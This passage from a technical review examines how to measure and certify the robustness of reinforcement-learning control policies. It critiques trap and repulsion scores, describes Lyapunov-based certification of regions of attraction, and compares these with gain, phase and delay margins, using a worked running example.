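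The running example shows that MBR can rank a policy that fails above one that is safe. If states of 1.5 and beyond are unsafe, the policy fails immediately from a start at 1.4, next to the unsafe set, because it moves the state to 2.07 in one step. The one-step exponent at 1.4 is +1.24, which would count as strong repulsion. If the policy is instead u = −1.5s, the closed loop is f(s) = 0.5s and every start moves straight towards the goal. The exponent is then −0.69 everywhere, so MBR would rank this policy below the first.

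It also conflicts with the bound in the same paper. A higher σ means a safer policy under MBR, but under the bound it means that the policy provably tolerates less. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) is consistent with the bound. It studies classifiers that transform each input continuously over time, treats high growth as vulnerability to small malicious changes in the input, and penalises that growth in training. When Kuehn and Wöhrer penalised growth over the whole time interval, the exponents fell almost everywhere but the classifications hardly changed. Growth near a decision boundary can therefore vary a great deal without the boundary moving.

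The grid-world results give MBR little support either. On Scattered Blocks, MBR was slightly higher for the untrained policy, which hardly ever reached the goal, than for the trained one. Nasir and Zenati call a value between 0.08 and 0.11 healthy for this world, and the untrained policy's MBR falls within that range. In the U-Shape Trap, MBR was 0.0911 at both episode 750 and episode 1,200, while TASAS fell from 1.98 to 0.07. The large rise in MBR on Simple Wall fits their interpretation, but almost any change from disorganised to purposeful movement might produce it.

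The published pseudocode may explain some of this. It computes Φ only for cells outside the obstacles, then compares each cell with its neighbours to the right and below, even if a neighbour is an obstacle cell that has no Φ. This affects many of the cells that MBR averages. If the program fills the missing entries with zeros, for example, the score will partly reflect where the obstacles are. The pseudocode also can't produce a negative exponent, so strong convergence gets the same score as no change at all. End positions on the grid are whole numbers, so two neighbouring runs end either in the same cell, for which the program leaves the exponent at zero, or at least one cell apart, which gives an exponent of zero or more.

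Even a corrected MBR would be an average, which can hide one weak spot in an otherwise strong barrier. Counting the boundary cells that lead to a collision would be simpler. Computing Φ already involves simulating a run from each of these cells, so the count would take almost no extra computation.

### Counting traps

ASAS and TASAS are more useful because they depend on where runs end. They are closer to coverage than to a margin. If the running example has walls at 2 and −2 and starts are drawn uniformly from −1.2 to 1.2, then after enough steps about 83 percent of runs are at the goal and 8 percent at each wall. With a threshold low enough to count the walls, ASAS and TASAS are both 0.2. For the same policy, drawing starts from −2 to 2 would raise both scores to 1, and drawing them from −0.99 to 0.99 would lower both to 0, even though some of those starts are only 0.01 from the edge.

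Unlike coverage, the scores depend on how the runs spread over the cells. Suppose 90 of 100 runs end evenly across nine goal cells, and the other ten end in one trap. The highest count in any goal cell is 10, the same as the count in the trap, so ASAS is 1 even though 90 percent of the runs succeed. If larger cells merged the whole goal into one, ASAS would be 0.11.

TASAS also has less resolution than you would expect from its formula. Nasir and Zenati evaluate deterministic policies, and the pseudocode starts every new run from the same state, p. If the environment is also deterministic, all the runs are identical, so E(p) is either 0 or 1 and each peak counts in full or not at all. A run that needs slightly more than the allowed number of steps counts the same as one that is stuck forever.

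The meaning of a small TASAS is also unclear. Nasir and Zenati describe a value of 0.0544 on Simple Wall as near zero and a sign that the policy has no persistent traps, yet they describe 0.0550 on Scattered Blocks as evidence of a minor but persistent trap. By their definition, any value above zero confirms at least one trap, so both policies should have one.

Nasir and Zenati conclude from the LunarLander result that the policy is "demonstrably unsafe". However, they varied only the horizontal and vertical starting position, two of the eight components of the state, and set the velocities, angle and leg contacts to zero. The value of 3.90 therefore describes landers that begin upright and motionless at various points in the air, and the result could be quite different for landers that begin with some speed or tilt. It is also not an estimate of how often the policy fails from the task's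 usual starting states.

Two landers with the same position can differ in the other six components of the state. A lander passing over a point falls into the same cell of the position map as one that has come to rest there, and restarting from a peak requires choosing values for the missing components. The map of σ also measures only how changes in starting position affect later position. It leaves out growth caused by changes in velocity or angle, so the full exponent must be equal or higher.

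The score is still a good reason to investigate this policy. Many runs in the slice ended away from the pad, and the map shows where they went, which an average return would not. Replaying those runs next with all eight components would show whether the landers crash, hover, or settle safely beside the pad.

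## Proving or estimating the region for a trained policy

A *Lyapunov function* can prove convergence to the goal from every starting state in a region, whereas simulated runs only cover the starting states tested. The function gives each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step of the closed loop.

### Decrease on a level set

In the running example, take V(s) = s². One step changes it by

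V(f(s)) − V(s) = s² · ((1 + s²)²/4 − 1)

This is negative for every s strictly between −1 and 1, except at 0. At s = 0.9, for instance, V drops from 0.81 to 0.663. For any level ρ below 1, the *level set* is the set of all states with V(s) ≤ ρ. A run that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise above ρ. V also can't level off above 0, because outside any small neighbourhood of 0 it drops by at least some fixed amount per step. Every run that starts in the set therefore converges to 0. As ρ approaches 1, the level sets fill the whole region of attraction.

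The argument fails if the check that V decreases covers only part of the level set. Suppose the closed loop is s′ = −0.8s and the check covers the interval from −0.2 to 0.9. A run from 0.9 jumps to −0.72, outside the interval, even though V fell. The check supports only the largest level set that fits inside the interval, |s| ≤ 0.2. A proof therefore also has to show that every state in the region has its next state inside the checked area.

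The distance from a start to the edge of a certified region is a lower limit on its starting-state margin, and it can be far below the true value. In the version of the running example where the policy pushes 0.05 too far, the state settles at 0.101. The squared distance from 0.101 falls everywhere in the region of attraction, which runs from −1.047 to 0.946. But its level sets are symmetric about 0.101, so the largest one that fits, which is the certified region, runs only from −0.744 to 0.946 and leaves out 15 percent of the region of attraction. The certified margin of 0.046 is exact for a start at 0.9, but for a start at −0.7 the certified margin is 0.044 and the true margin is 0.347.

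### Why a discounted value function falls short

Reinforcement learning often supplies a candidate for free. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the discounted return from each state. With the sign reversed, this is a discounted future cost J. If c(s) is the cost of the current step, then

J(s) = c(s) + γJ(f(s))

and rearranging shows that J falls over a step only if c(s) is greater than (1 − γ)J(s). Suppose a converging run has costs of 0.01, then 1, then nothing, and γ = 0.9. J is 0.91 at the start and 1 a step later, because the expensive step is now closer and no longer discounted. J can also stay finite when a run never converges. In the running example, with a cost of s² per step and γ = 0.99, J is only 100 at the resting point s = 1.

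Tariq and colleagues tried the critics of trained policies as Lyapunov functions on 50 closed loops. They obtained no region for 48 of them, and a region covering at most 0.3 percent of the starting states for the other two. Inaccurate critics may partly explain this, but the discount factor in training was only 0.916, so even an exact critic would decrease from one step to the next only where the current cost exceeded 8.4 percent of the critic's value.

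Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, repair the value function by adding a learned correction and relaxing the condition on it. V no longer has to fall at every step. Instead, a weighted average of its next M values has to be lower than its current value:

(1/M) · Σ σᵢ(s) · V(sᵢ) < V(s), summed over i = 1 to M

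Here sᵢ is the state i steps later. A second network outputs the weights σᵢ for each state, which must be nonnegative and average at least 1. At least one of the next M values of V must then be lower than V(s), because otherwise the weighted average would be at least V(s). The same argument applies from that lower state, so although V may rise in between, every run passes through a sequence of ever lower values, at most M steps apart.

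Long and colleagues first test this on linear systems, including the plant of the running example with a cost of s² + u² per step. The optimal policy stabilises that plant whenever γ is above 1/3, but an earlier method based on one-step decrease could prove this only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers the limit to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. Because the state has only one component, every candidate function in this comparison is a multiple of s², which decreases exactly when the policy is stable. The gap therefore comes from the conditions used in the proof, not from the choice of function.

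For nonlinear tasks, Long and colleagues trained corrections for several existing policies. The condition held at all 10,000 test states of the pendulum swing-up task with M = 15, and at all one million test states of the cart-pole swing-up with M = 20. These results are far more encouraging than the perturbation limit of 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ that Nasir and Zenati certified on the same pendulum task, but they are based on samples and are not a proof. The test also excludes a small ball around the goal, because trained policies often settle only near the goal. Since V may rise temporarily, a run can leave the level set and come back, so the resulting region supports a claim about convergence but not about safety.

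### The accumulated cost

Tariq and colleagues remove the discount instead. Their policies turn or move a rigid body to a goal in four settings, named after the mathematical groups that describe them. The settings are SO(2), rotation in a plane (one state component); SO(3), rotation in space (three); SE(2), position and heading in a plane (three); and SE(3), position and orientation in space (six). At each step, the policy commands a turn or displacement of limited size. It observes only the error between the state and the goal, so one region applies to every goal.

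Let ℓ(s) be the distance from the goal. The *accumulated cost* of a start is the undiscounted sum of ℓ² along its run, and it satisfies the one-step equation

W(s) = ℓ(s)² + W(f(s))

W therefore falls by exactly ℓ² at every step. If runs that start near the goal converge to it exponentially fast, W is finite inside the region of attraction, grows without limit towards its edge, and is infinite outside it. These properties make W a *maximal Lyapunov function*. As the level rises, its level sets take the shape of the region and fill all of it. In the running example, with ℓ(s) = |s|, W is 2.31 at a start of 0.9 and 5.55 at 0.99. Each further tenfold reduction in the distance to 1 adds about 3.3.

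For a trained policy there is usually no formula for W. Tariq and colleagues train a network V to satisfy the one-step equation, which requires only single transitions instead of runs simulated to their end. This would fail near the goal, because the decrease ℓ² becomes smaller than the network's errors, so they use the linearised closed loop to fix the shape of V there. Further from the goal, V depends increasingly on the network. In the running example, the slope at 0 is 0.5, so near 0 W(s) is close to Ps², where P = 1 + 0.25P and hence P = 4/3.

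The method also works only if the goal is a stable resting point, which training doesn't ensure. Tariq and colleagues subtract the policy's output at the goal from all its outputs, then estimate the Jacobian there. They keep a policy only if every eigenvalue is at most 0.99 in magnitude. Of 48 policies, 39 passed. The nine failures include all six SAC and TD3 policies on SE(3). For these six, the subtraction made the goal a resting point, but an unstable one, so they have no certified region. The original six might still be good enough for some purposes, since they typically settled with the body within 0.14 to 0.17 radians and 0.07 to 0.17 length units of the goal.

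### Choosing the level

The next task is to find the highest safe level of V inside a search ball of radius 2.75 around the goal. A point in the ball fails if V doesn't decrease at the next state or if that state lies outside the ball. The level rule picks a value just below the smallest V at any failing point found so far.

1. Test 1.2 million random points and set the level from the failures among them.
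2. Start a gradient search from 32,768 points inside the resulting region, moving each towards a larger increase in V or towards leaving the ball.
3. If the search finds failing points, lower the level to exclude them and search again. Stop after a round that finds none, or after 50 rounds.
4. Repeat the search from new starting points.

In the running example with V = s², suppose the samples nearest the edge are 0.95 and 1.05. The rule would first set the level just below 1.1025, which wrongly includes the state 1.04. If the search then reached 1.01, the level would drop to just below 1.0201, and further rounds could bring it closer to the correct value of 1. In the experiments, the search's first run lowered the level set by the samples on 59 of 94 closed loops.

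Tariq and colleagues don't apply the decrease test within about 0.1 of the goal, because V changes too little there. Instead, they sample points there and check that the next state stays in the region and that the run converges.

They also prove that such a region is valid if V is close enough to W. With their settings, V would have to differ from W by less than 0.005 everywhere in the region, where W can reach 265. The typical relative error of a trained V was between 0.05 and 6.7 percent, and they know of no trained V that meets the condition. The theorem motivates the method, but the evidence that each region is valid comes from the checks it passed.

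### How much of the region the method recovers

On 31 of the 39 policies, the region from the learned function covered the whole search ball, but so did the regions from two simple quadratic functions. The main exception was a TD3 policy on SO(3), where the learned function's region covered the whole ball and each quadratic's region contained less than 0.01 percent of starts. Every sampled start in the ball converged for all 39 policies, so the size of the ball limited the result in nearly every case.

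For a harder test, Tariq and colleagues distorted the actuators of the same policies, either scaling the commands by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 or rotating them by 5 to 40 degrees. They screened 300 of these closed loops and kept the 55 on which the better quadratic region fell at least five percentage points short of the converging part of the ball. All 55 are on SE(2) or SE(3). The comparison therefore shows how well the learned function performs where quadratics do badly. They used W itself as the reference, computing it by simulating 3,000 steps from each sample point.

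| Function | Median share of the reference region |
|---|---|
| Learned accumulated cost | 99.9% |
| Network trained only to decrease | 73.0% |
| Squared distance | 59.1% |
| Quadratic from the linearised closed loop | 58.5% |

The learned region was larger than the quadratic one on all 55 loops, and the overall advantage was large. However, the learned region recovered less than 99 percent of the reference region on 19 loops, and only 66 percent on the worst. The reference is itself estimated from samples, and a more thorough search of three reference regions cut one from 63.5 to 60.5 percent of starts.

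Training the function was also slow, taking 2.5 to 6.7 hours per loop on two processor threads, compared with 18 to 48 minutes to simulate the reference. Simulation is therefore better for someone who only wants an estimate of the region. The learned function is more useful when the region needs close checking, because one round of gradient search takes about 26 minutes on it and would take about eight days on the simulated W.

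The model behind these regions leaves out inertia and motor limits and assumes the body carries out each command exactly. Tariq and colleagues therefore also ran two of the policies on a simulated satellite and a simulated underwater vehicle, with a separate controller tracking the commands. They did 200 runs on each vehicle, and none left its region.

### Losing a certificate without losing the margin

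Tariq and colleagues tested the regions computed without actuator distortion on the 32 closed loops with rotated commands. In 21 of these loops, including all 16 with rotations of 30 or 40 degrees, there were sampled points where V no longer fell or the next state left the ball. Yet every sampled start in the old regions still converged. Rotating the command presumably bends the path, so V can rise along part of it even though the path still ends at the goal.

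A failed certificate or a smaller certified region is therefore not evidence that the starting-state margin has shrunk. For one PPO policy on SE(3), the certified region covered 65 percent of starts with accurate actuators and about 47 percent when recomputed with a 40-degree rotation, but every sampled start in the search ball converged in both cases. The guarantee covers fewer starts with the rotation, which may be a reason to restrict where the robot starts but is not by itself a reason to retrain the policy.

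A certificate can be just as conservative when nothing has changed. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) studies a PID controller, which computes its action from the current error, the running sum of past errors and the latest change in error. Its three gains are learned by gradient descent on a single-step cost function, not by standard reinforcement learning. On a small nonlinear plant, the best quadratic function found certified 88.4 percent of random starts. In simulations of 100,000 starts for 200 steps, only 0.52 percent diverged. About 11 percent of starts were neither certified nor seen to fail. Treating the uncertified share as the failure rate would overestimate failures by a factor of 22.

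### Proof, statistical bounds and search

Only the SO(2) regions of Tariq and colleagues have a formal proof. They divide the one-dimensional search ball into 16,384 cells and use *interval arithmetic*, which turns a range of inputs into a guaranteed range of outputs, to bound the next state and the change in V across each cell. If the bounds for a cell are too loose, they split it and try again. They confirmed all 11 regions this way, though for one they had to lower the level by about a millionth. With six state components, the same resolution would require 2⁸⁴ cells (about 2 × 10²⁵).

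Modern verifiers do better by splitting cells only where necessary. Long and colleagues used one, α,β-CROWN, to prove regions for a simulated drone with six state components, but they trained the controller together with V, so training could change the policy until the proof succeeded. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach and reports certified regions 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Neither result helps someone who wants to keep an already trained policy unchanged.

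A finite-sample bound needs much less computation. Tariq and colleagues drew a million fresh points in the search ball for each closed loop. On 93 of the 94 loops, they found no failing points inside the region. If such points made up a fraction p of the ball, the chance of missing them all would be at most e^(−1,000,000p). With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, p is therefore at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, in any number of dimensions. But this limits the volume of the failing set, not how close it can be to a given start. A failing patch of that volume would be less than a ten-thousandth of a radian wide on SO(2), but in the six dimensions of SE(3) it could be a ball of radius 0.43, about a sixth of the radius of the search ball.

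Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate the worst value in the region instead of the volume. They work in continuous time, where V's rate of change must be negative throughout the region. They run many randomised uphill searches for the highest rate and fit an *extreme-value distribution*, the kind of curve statisticians fit to record floods, to the best results from each batch. The upper end of the fitted curve estimates the highest rate anywhere in the region. If a confidence limit on that end is below zero, SCORE accepts the region. The confidence level holds only if the searches have explored the region thoroughly and the highest point is an isolated peak of regular shape. A finite set of runs generally can't confirm the first condition, so Zanotta and colleagues call the certificate conditional.

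Within ten minutes, SCORE handled a system with 500 state components, whereas the formal methods in the comparison reached their limits at between 2 and 20. That system was linear, so the eigenvalues of its matrix would have shown almost at once whether it was stable. The result shows that SCORE can run at this size, but Zanotta and colleagues didn't test whether it would find a small patch of failing states in the closed loop of a learned policy. On a two-dimensional nonlinear oscillator, a formal method certified 95 percent of the true region. SCORE certified 83 percent with the same V and 37 percent with a simpler V of its own, so the choice of V reduced the certified region more than the statistical method did.

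A guarantee can also be probabilistic because the system itself is random. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) requires V to fall on average wherever it is below a level c. If it does, a run starting from s₀ has a probability of at least 1 − V(s₀)/c of keeping V below c and converging to the goal. If V(s₀) is a quarter of c, that probability is at least 75 percent. A solver can check the condition formally, so the percentage reflects the random disturbances, whereas in SCORE it reflects confidence in the check. The theorem requires the disturbances to vanish at the goal, so it doesn't cover a robot that keeps getting pushed even at the goal.

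A search that finds no counterexample gives the weakest assurance, as two of Tariq and colleagues' cases show. One SO(2) policy has a second resting point inside the search ball, from which the state never reaches the goal. The regions of both quadratics extend past this point by less than a hundred-thousandth of a radian, and neither the samples nor the search detected this, even in one dimension. For a PPO policy on SE(3), the first search left a region covering 60.5 percent of starts. A search with a different setting found two failing points at the edge of the ball, which cut the region to 52.5 percent. Repeating the original search from new starting points had missed both.

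| Assurance | Main assumption | State components | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof for an existing policy (Tariq and colleagues) | The model is exact | 1 | At least 16,384 cells, rising steeply with dimension |
| Formal proof for a policy trained with V (Long and colleagues) | The model is exact and the policy may change | 6 | Rises with the number of steps averaged |
| Finite-sample bound (Tariq and colleagues) | Test points are independent and random | Up to 6 | A million one-step checks |
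| Extreme-value bound (Zanotta and colleagues) | The searches explore thoroughly and the peak is regular | 500, linear system without a learned policy | Under 10 minutes |
| Search without a counterexample (Tariq and colleagues) | The search would have found any failure | Up to 6 | 7 to 145 minutes, after training V |

All five depend on the model of the closed loop. Tariq and colleagues could recompute their regions for a distorted actuator because they knew the distortion exactly. If an actuator delivers 80 percent of its command and nobody has noticed, even a formal proof applies to a different system from the one running.

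## Gain, phase and delay margins, and why they measure something else

An actuator that delivers only 80 percent of each command changes the closed loop at every step, whatever the starting state. Control engineers have long measured how much of this kind of error a controller tolerates. They call this tolerance a stability margin, but it is a different quantity from the starting-state margin.

### Errors that stay in the loop

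The *gain margin* is the range of constant factors by which one can multiply the action without making the goal unstable. A factor of 0.8 could represent a weak motor, and a factor of 1.2 a robot lighter than its model.

The *phase margin* is the extra lag that the loop tolerates, measured in degrees of one cycle. Lag matters because a policy corrects a deviation by pushing against it. If the deviation oscillates and the push comes late, part of the push goes the wrong way, and with enough lag it feeds the oscillation. The *delay margin* is a similar tolerance measured in time. It is the longest extra delay that the loop tolerates between measuring the state and acting on it.

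Close to the goal, the cubic term in the running example is negligible and the policy is u = −1.5s. Multiplying the action by g makes the next state (2 − 1.5g)s, so the state converges for any g between 2/3 and 2. The phase margin is 29 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.62 steps. With a delay of one whole step, the next state is 2sₜ − 1.5sₜ₋₁, and small deviations oscillate and grow by about 22 percent per step. Changing g doesn't help, because a delayed action large enough to overcome the doubling also makes the oscillation grow.

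All three errors persist for the whole run, unlike an initial-state perturbation.

### Linear loops have no edge

In a linear closed loop, multiplying the starting state by 1,000 multiplies every later state by 1,000. A run that converges to zero from a small starting state therefore also converges to zero from a large one in the same direction. A stable linear loop converges from every starting state, so its starting-state margin is infinite.

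The margin becomes finite when the policy or the plant is nonlinear, when the actuator has a limit, or when some states are forbidden. If the running example uses the linear policy u = −1.5s but the actuator can't push harder than 1, the region of attraction is −1 < s < 1, the same as with the cubic policy. The effect of a gain error on this region depends on where the error occurs. Scaling the command by 0.8 before the limit applies leaves the edge at 1, because the actuator still reaches its full push there. If the motor instead delivers only 80 percent of the limited command, both its full push and the edge drop to 0.8. The gain margin near the goal is the same in both cases.

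### Guaranteed margins and Doyle's counterexample

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the optimal policy for a linear plant with a quadratic cost when the policy receives the full state. In continuous time, the loop stays stable if the gain halves or rises without limit, and it tolerates at least 60 degrees of phase lag in each action channel. Postlethwaite (2000) summarises these margins in an e-mail, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*.

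Reinforcement learning policies usually act in discrete steps, where the guarantee is weaker. For the running example's plant with a cost of s² + u² per step, the optimal undiscounted policy is u = −1.618s. It tolerates gain factors from 0.618 to 1.854 and about 30 degrees of phase lag. Postlethwaite notes that the margins of sampled designs approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate rises. At a fixed rate there may be almost no margin. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-state plant on which a fractional gain increase of 2√σ destabilises the regulator, where σ is the weight on control effort in the cost. For σ = 0.0001, the increase is 2 percent.

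Often the policy receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise, the optimal controller is then the *linear-quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller. It estimates the state with a *Kalman filter*, which combines a model's predictions with the measurements, and applies the LQR gains to the estimate. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this controller has no guaranteed margins, even in continuous time.

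His counterexample has two state components, one measurement and one action. The filter predicts the effect of each action using the nominal gain. If the true gain is m times as large, the predictions are wrong, and the controller keeps acting on estimates that its own actions have made worse. Let f be the strength with which the regulator corrects the state and d the strength with which the filter corrects its estimate. Stability requires

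m < 1 + 1/(df)

In this example d and f are both at least 4, so a gain increase of 6.25 percent always destabilises the loop. Penalising state errors more heavily raises f, and assuming larger disturbances raises d. As both grow, the gain error that the loop can tolerate approaches zero, whether the gain is too high or too low.

However, the loop is linear, so with the correct gain it converges from every starting state. It therefore has an infinite starting-state margin, despite having almost no gain margin.

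### The learned version

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations. They discretised Doyle's plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds and searched for a policy with four parameters and no built-in knowledge of the plant. They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on the expected reward from each of 30,000 random initialisations.

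| Controller | Cost | Tolerated gain factors | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070 degrees |
| Policy search | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331 degrees |

The learned policy scored about 8 percent worse than the optimal controller on the training objective and was slightly less fragile, but a gain increase of 1.1 percent would still destabilise it. Venkataraman and Seiler computed the rewards and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. The experiment is therefore an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but it also shows that the thin margins come from the objective and not from noisy training. A better optimiser would have brought the policy closer to the LQG controller, which has even thinner margins.

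Their other example is a simplified flexible aircraft. They report its *disk margin*, a number m_d above 1 that covers gain and phase errors together. Multiplying the loop by any complex number in the disk whose diameter runs from 1/m_d to m_d on the real axis leaves it stable. The optimal controller had a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 repeated searches, the learned policies had returns 4 to 18 percent worse than the optimum, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. Policies with similar returns can therefore differ widely in the gain error they tolerate, from about 1 percent to more than 20 percent.

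Adding more disturbance during training may not widen the margins. On Doyle's plant, they shrink as the process noise grows, because the noise enters from outside the loop, whereas a gain error changes the loop itself. Randomly varying the gain during training did widen the margins, but lowered the reward.

Lee and colleagues link this fragility to how much data learning needs. In a discrete-time variant of Doyle's example, let σ be both the weight on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise. With N recorded trajectories from a fixed stabilising policy, the extra cost of a learned controller is at least proportional to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)) once N is large enough. Making σ 100 times smaller therefore requires 1,000 times as much data for the same extra cost, even though the cost of the optimal controller hardly changes. The bound covers any algorithm that turns the data into a stabilising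 linear controller, so it still applies when the policy is given a longer history of observations.

Lee and colleagues rightly call the example contrived, but they note that similar sensitivity appears in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. They also construct a version in which the plant is stable without control. Neither study measured the margins of deep neural-network policies, so the results show that training for return can produce thin margins, but they don't show how often this happens.

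### Turning up the gain in the running example

The running example shows how the two kinds of margin can move in opposite directions. Multiply the whole action by g, including the cubic term:

f(s) = (2 − 1.5g)s + 0.5gs³ = s · (2 − 1.5g + 0.5gs²)

The state shrinks whenever the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. At s = 0 this requires g to be between 2/3 and 2, as before. For such a g, the factor rises as |s| grows and reaches 1 at

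|s| = √(3 − 2/g)

Every start inside this limit converges and every start beyond it runs away, so the limit is the edge of the region of attraction.

| Gain g | Edge of the region | Further increase tolerated | Further decrease tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 2.5 times | to 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | to 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.33 times | to 44% |
| 1.9 | 1.40 | 1.05 times | to 35% |

A higher gain gives the policy a stronger inward push far from the goal, so more starts succeed, but it also causes more overshoot near the goal. As g approaches 2, the edge of the region of successful starts approaches 1.41, while the room for more gain disappears. Tuning g only for the widest region would therefore produce a loop that almost any further increase destabilises. The region's width and the gain margin agree better when the gain is lowered. As g falls towards 2/3, the region shrinks to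 nothing just as the loop loses its tolerance for a weaker actuator.

Changing the cubic coefficient can move the edge without affecting the gain margin. With u = −1.5s + cs³, the edge is at √(0.5/c), which is 1 for the original c = 0.5, 0.1 for c = 50 and 10 for c = 0.005. The gain margin is 2/3 to 2 in all three cases, because it depends only on the policy's slope at the goal. The gain margin therefore gives no bound on the starting-state margin.

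A policy can tolerate a change in starting state and a change in gain separately but fail when both occur together. The original policy tolerates a start at 0.9 with the correct gain, and a gain of 0.8 from a start near the goal. With a gain of 0.8, however, the edge of the tolerated starting range is at 0.71, so the state diverges from a start at 0.9.

The state also does not necessarily run away when the goal loses stability. At g = 2.1, almost every start within about 1.43 of the goal ends up alternating between 0.378 and −0.378, which still counts as success under practical stability with a tolerance of 0.5.

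### Estimating feedback margins from runs

For a linear loop, engineers compute these margins from a model. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, estimate them by running the policy:

1. Reset the system to a state close to the goal.
2. Multiply every action by a chosen factor, or feed the policy observations that are a chosen number of steps old.
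3. Run the system and check whether it stays near the goal after an initial settling period.
4. Repeat with other factors or delays, using binary search to find the largest error that still passes.

Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, which balances a rod on the end of a rotating arm. Each run lasted five seconds, and a setting passed if the arm stayed within 8 degrees and the rod within 4 degrees throughout the last second of each of five runs. Longer simulations later showed that some controllers that had appeared stable were unstable.

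They trained controllers in simulation for return alone, or for return together with one of the margins, and then ran them on the real pendulum. Each method produced five controllers, and each controller had five runs per condition. These are the shares of runs in which the rod fell more than 20 degrees from upright:

| Training objective | Unmodified pendulum | 2 grams added |
|---|---|---|
| Return only | 80% | 100% |
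| Return and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Return and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% |

The estimated gain margin clearly helped predict which controllers would still work when moved to hardware. The delay margin helped much less, perhaps because its estimates were noisier, as Turchetta and colleagues suggest. They also compared controllers trained directly on the hardware, but only one per method. With 9 grams added, the controller trained for return alone always failed and the other never did. With 5 grams added and extra motor and sensor noise, neither failed, and the controller trained for return alone achieved a higher return.

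Tests must start close to the goal to measure a feedback margin. In the running example, a start at s₀ converges only if g is above 2/(3 − s₀²). Tests from 0.1 would put the lowest tolerable gain at 0.669, close to the true 2/3, but tests from 0.9 would put it at 0.913. The second figure is correct for starts at 0.9, but it reflects both the feedback margin and the distance to the edge. The result also depends on the pass criterion. If staying within 0.5 of the goal counted as a pass, the upper limit would be about 2.18 instead of 2.

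### Linearising the policy

Another approach replaces the policy near the goal with its slope and then applies linear theory. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, describes the *generalised stability margin*, a number between 0 and 1 for a linear controller and its plant. The controller also stabilises any other linear plant whose distance from the first, on a matching scale called the ν-gap, is below this number. The margin is about 0.2 for the linearised running example. Wafi warns that the formula can't be applied directly to a neural network, only to a linearisation that is justified around a resting point.

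Kim (2022), in *Improved Robustness Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Embedded Control Systems*, shows how misleading a linearisation can be. Kim's policy, trained with the DDPG algorithm, balances a pendulum whose mass and length may differ from their assumed values. Kim uses *μ-analysis*, which looks for the smallest error in specified parameters, such as mass and length, that makes a linearised loop unstable.

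Changing the mass or length moves the point where the policy's torque balances gravity, and the slope of the policy may be very different there. The usual linearisation keeps the slope from the old resting point. It showed no instability for any mass from 0.7 to 3 kilograms and any length from 0.75 to 1.25 metres, although a large part of that range is unstable. Kim's improved version estimates how far the resting point moves. For a pendulum of 2 kilograms and 1 metre, it put the smallest destabilising error at about 1.7, but the true figure was about 0.2. The error here is the larger of the mass error in kilograms and the length error in metres.

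Kim attributes most of the remaining gap to abrupt changes in the policy's output. The running example avoids this problem because scaling the action leaves the resting point at 0. Even the figure of 0.2 shows only when the resting point becomes unstable, not which starting states reach it.

A polynomial can keep some of the curvature that a linearisation discards. *Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) approximates a trained policy with a linear-quadratic polynomial and analyses the result with a Lyapunov function. Its tests in simulation and on hardware agreed with the analysis, but a poor approximation can give wrong answers. In the running example, fitting linear and squared terms to the policy by least squares over starts from −1 to 1 gives u = −1.2s, because the squared term vanishes by symmetry. This substitute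 converges from every start and tolerates gains from 0.83 to 2.5, so it gets both the region of convergence and the gain margin wrong. This kind of analysis therefore needs a bound on the difference between the polynomial and the real policy.

### Guaranteeing gain tolerance from a set of starts

Some recent methods build feedback margins into the policy. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) shows how to compute a disk margin for a neural-network controller and how to train one to maximise reward while keeping a specified margin. *React to Surprises* (2025) restricts the policy to a family whose structure guarantees a stable closed loop, regardless of how training goes.

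Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certify both kinds of tolerance together. Their controller balances a pendulum using a torque limit only slightly above what is needed to hold it horizontal. At each moment, the torque can differ from the command by up to 25 percent, which includes every constant gain from 0.75 to 1.25. They look for a single set of starting states from which the pendulum stays in the set and remains stable under all these errors. The sizes below are areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

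| Method | Certified area |
|---|---|
| Older method based on matrix inequalities | 0.80 |
| Same controller and Lyapunov-type function, checked with α,β-CROWN | 6.0 |
| Same controller, retrained function | 7.1 |
| Controller and function trained together | 8.1 |

Most of the improvement came from checking the same controller more precisely, as one would expect if the older certificate was very conservative. In the running example, the corresponding set for gains between 0.75 and 1.25 is |s| < 0.577, even if the gain changes at every step. This set is more useful to an operator than separate figures of 1 for the start and 2/3 to 2 for the gain, because any start in the set is safe with any gain in the range.

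Wafi shows that the system converges from every starting state, with any finite constant delay, if the policy's action changes little enough when the state changes. However, this result requires a linear plant that settles without control, so it doesn't apply to a plant that doubles its state at every step.

### Other meanings of "stability margin"

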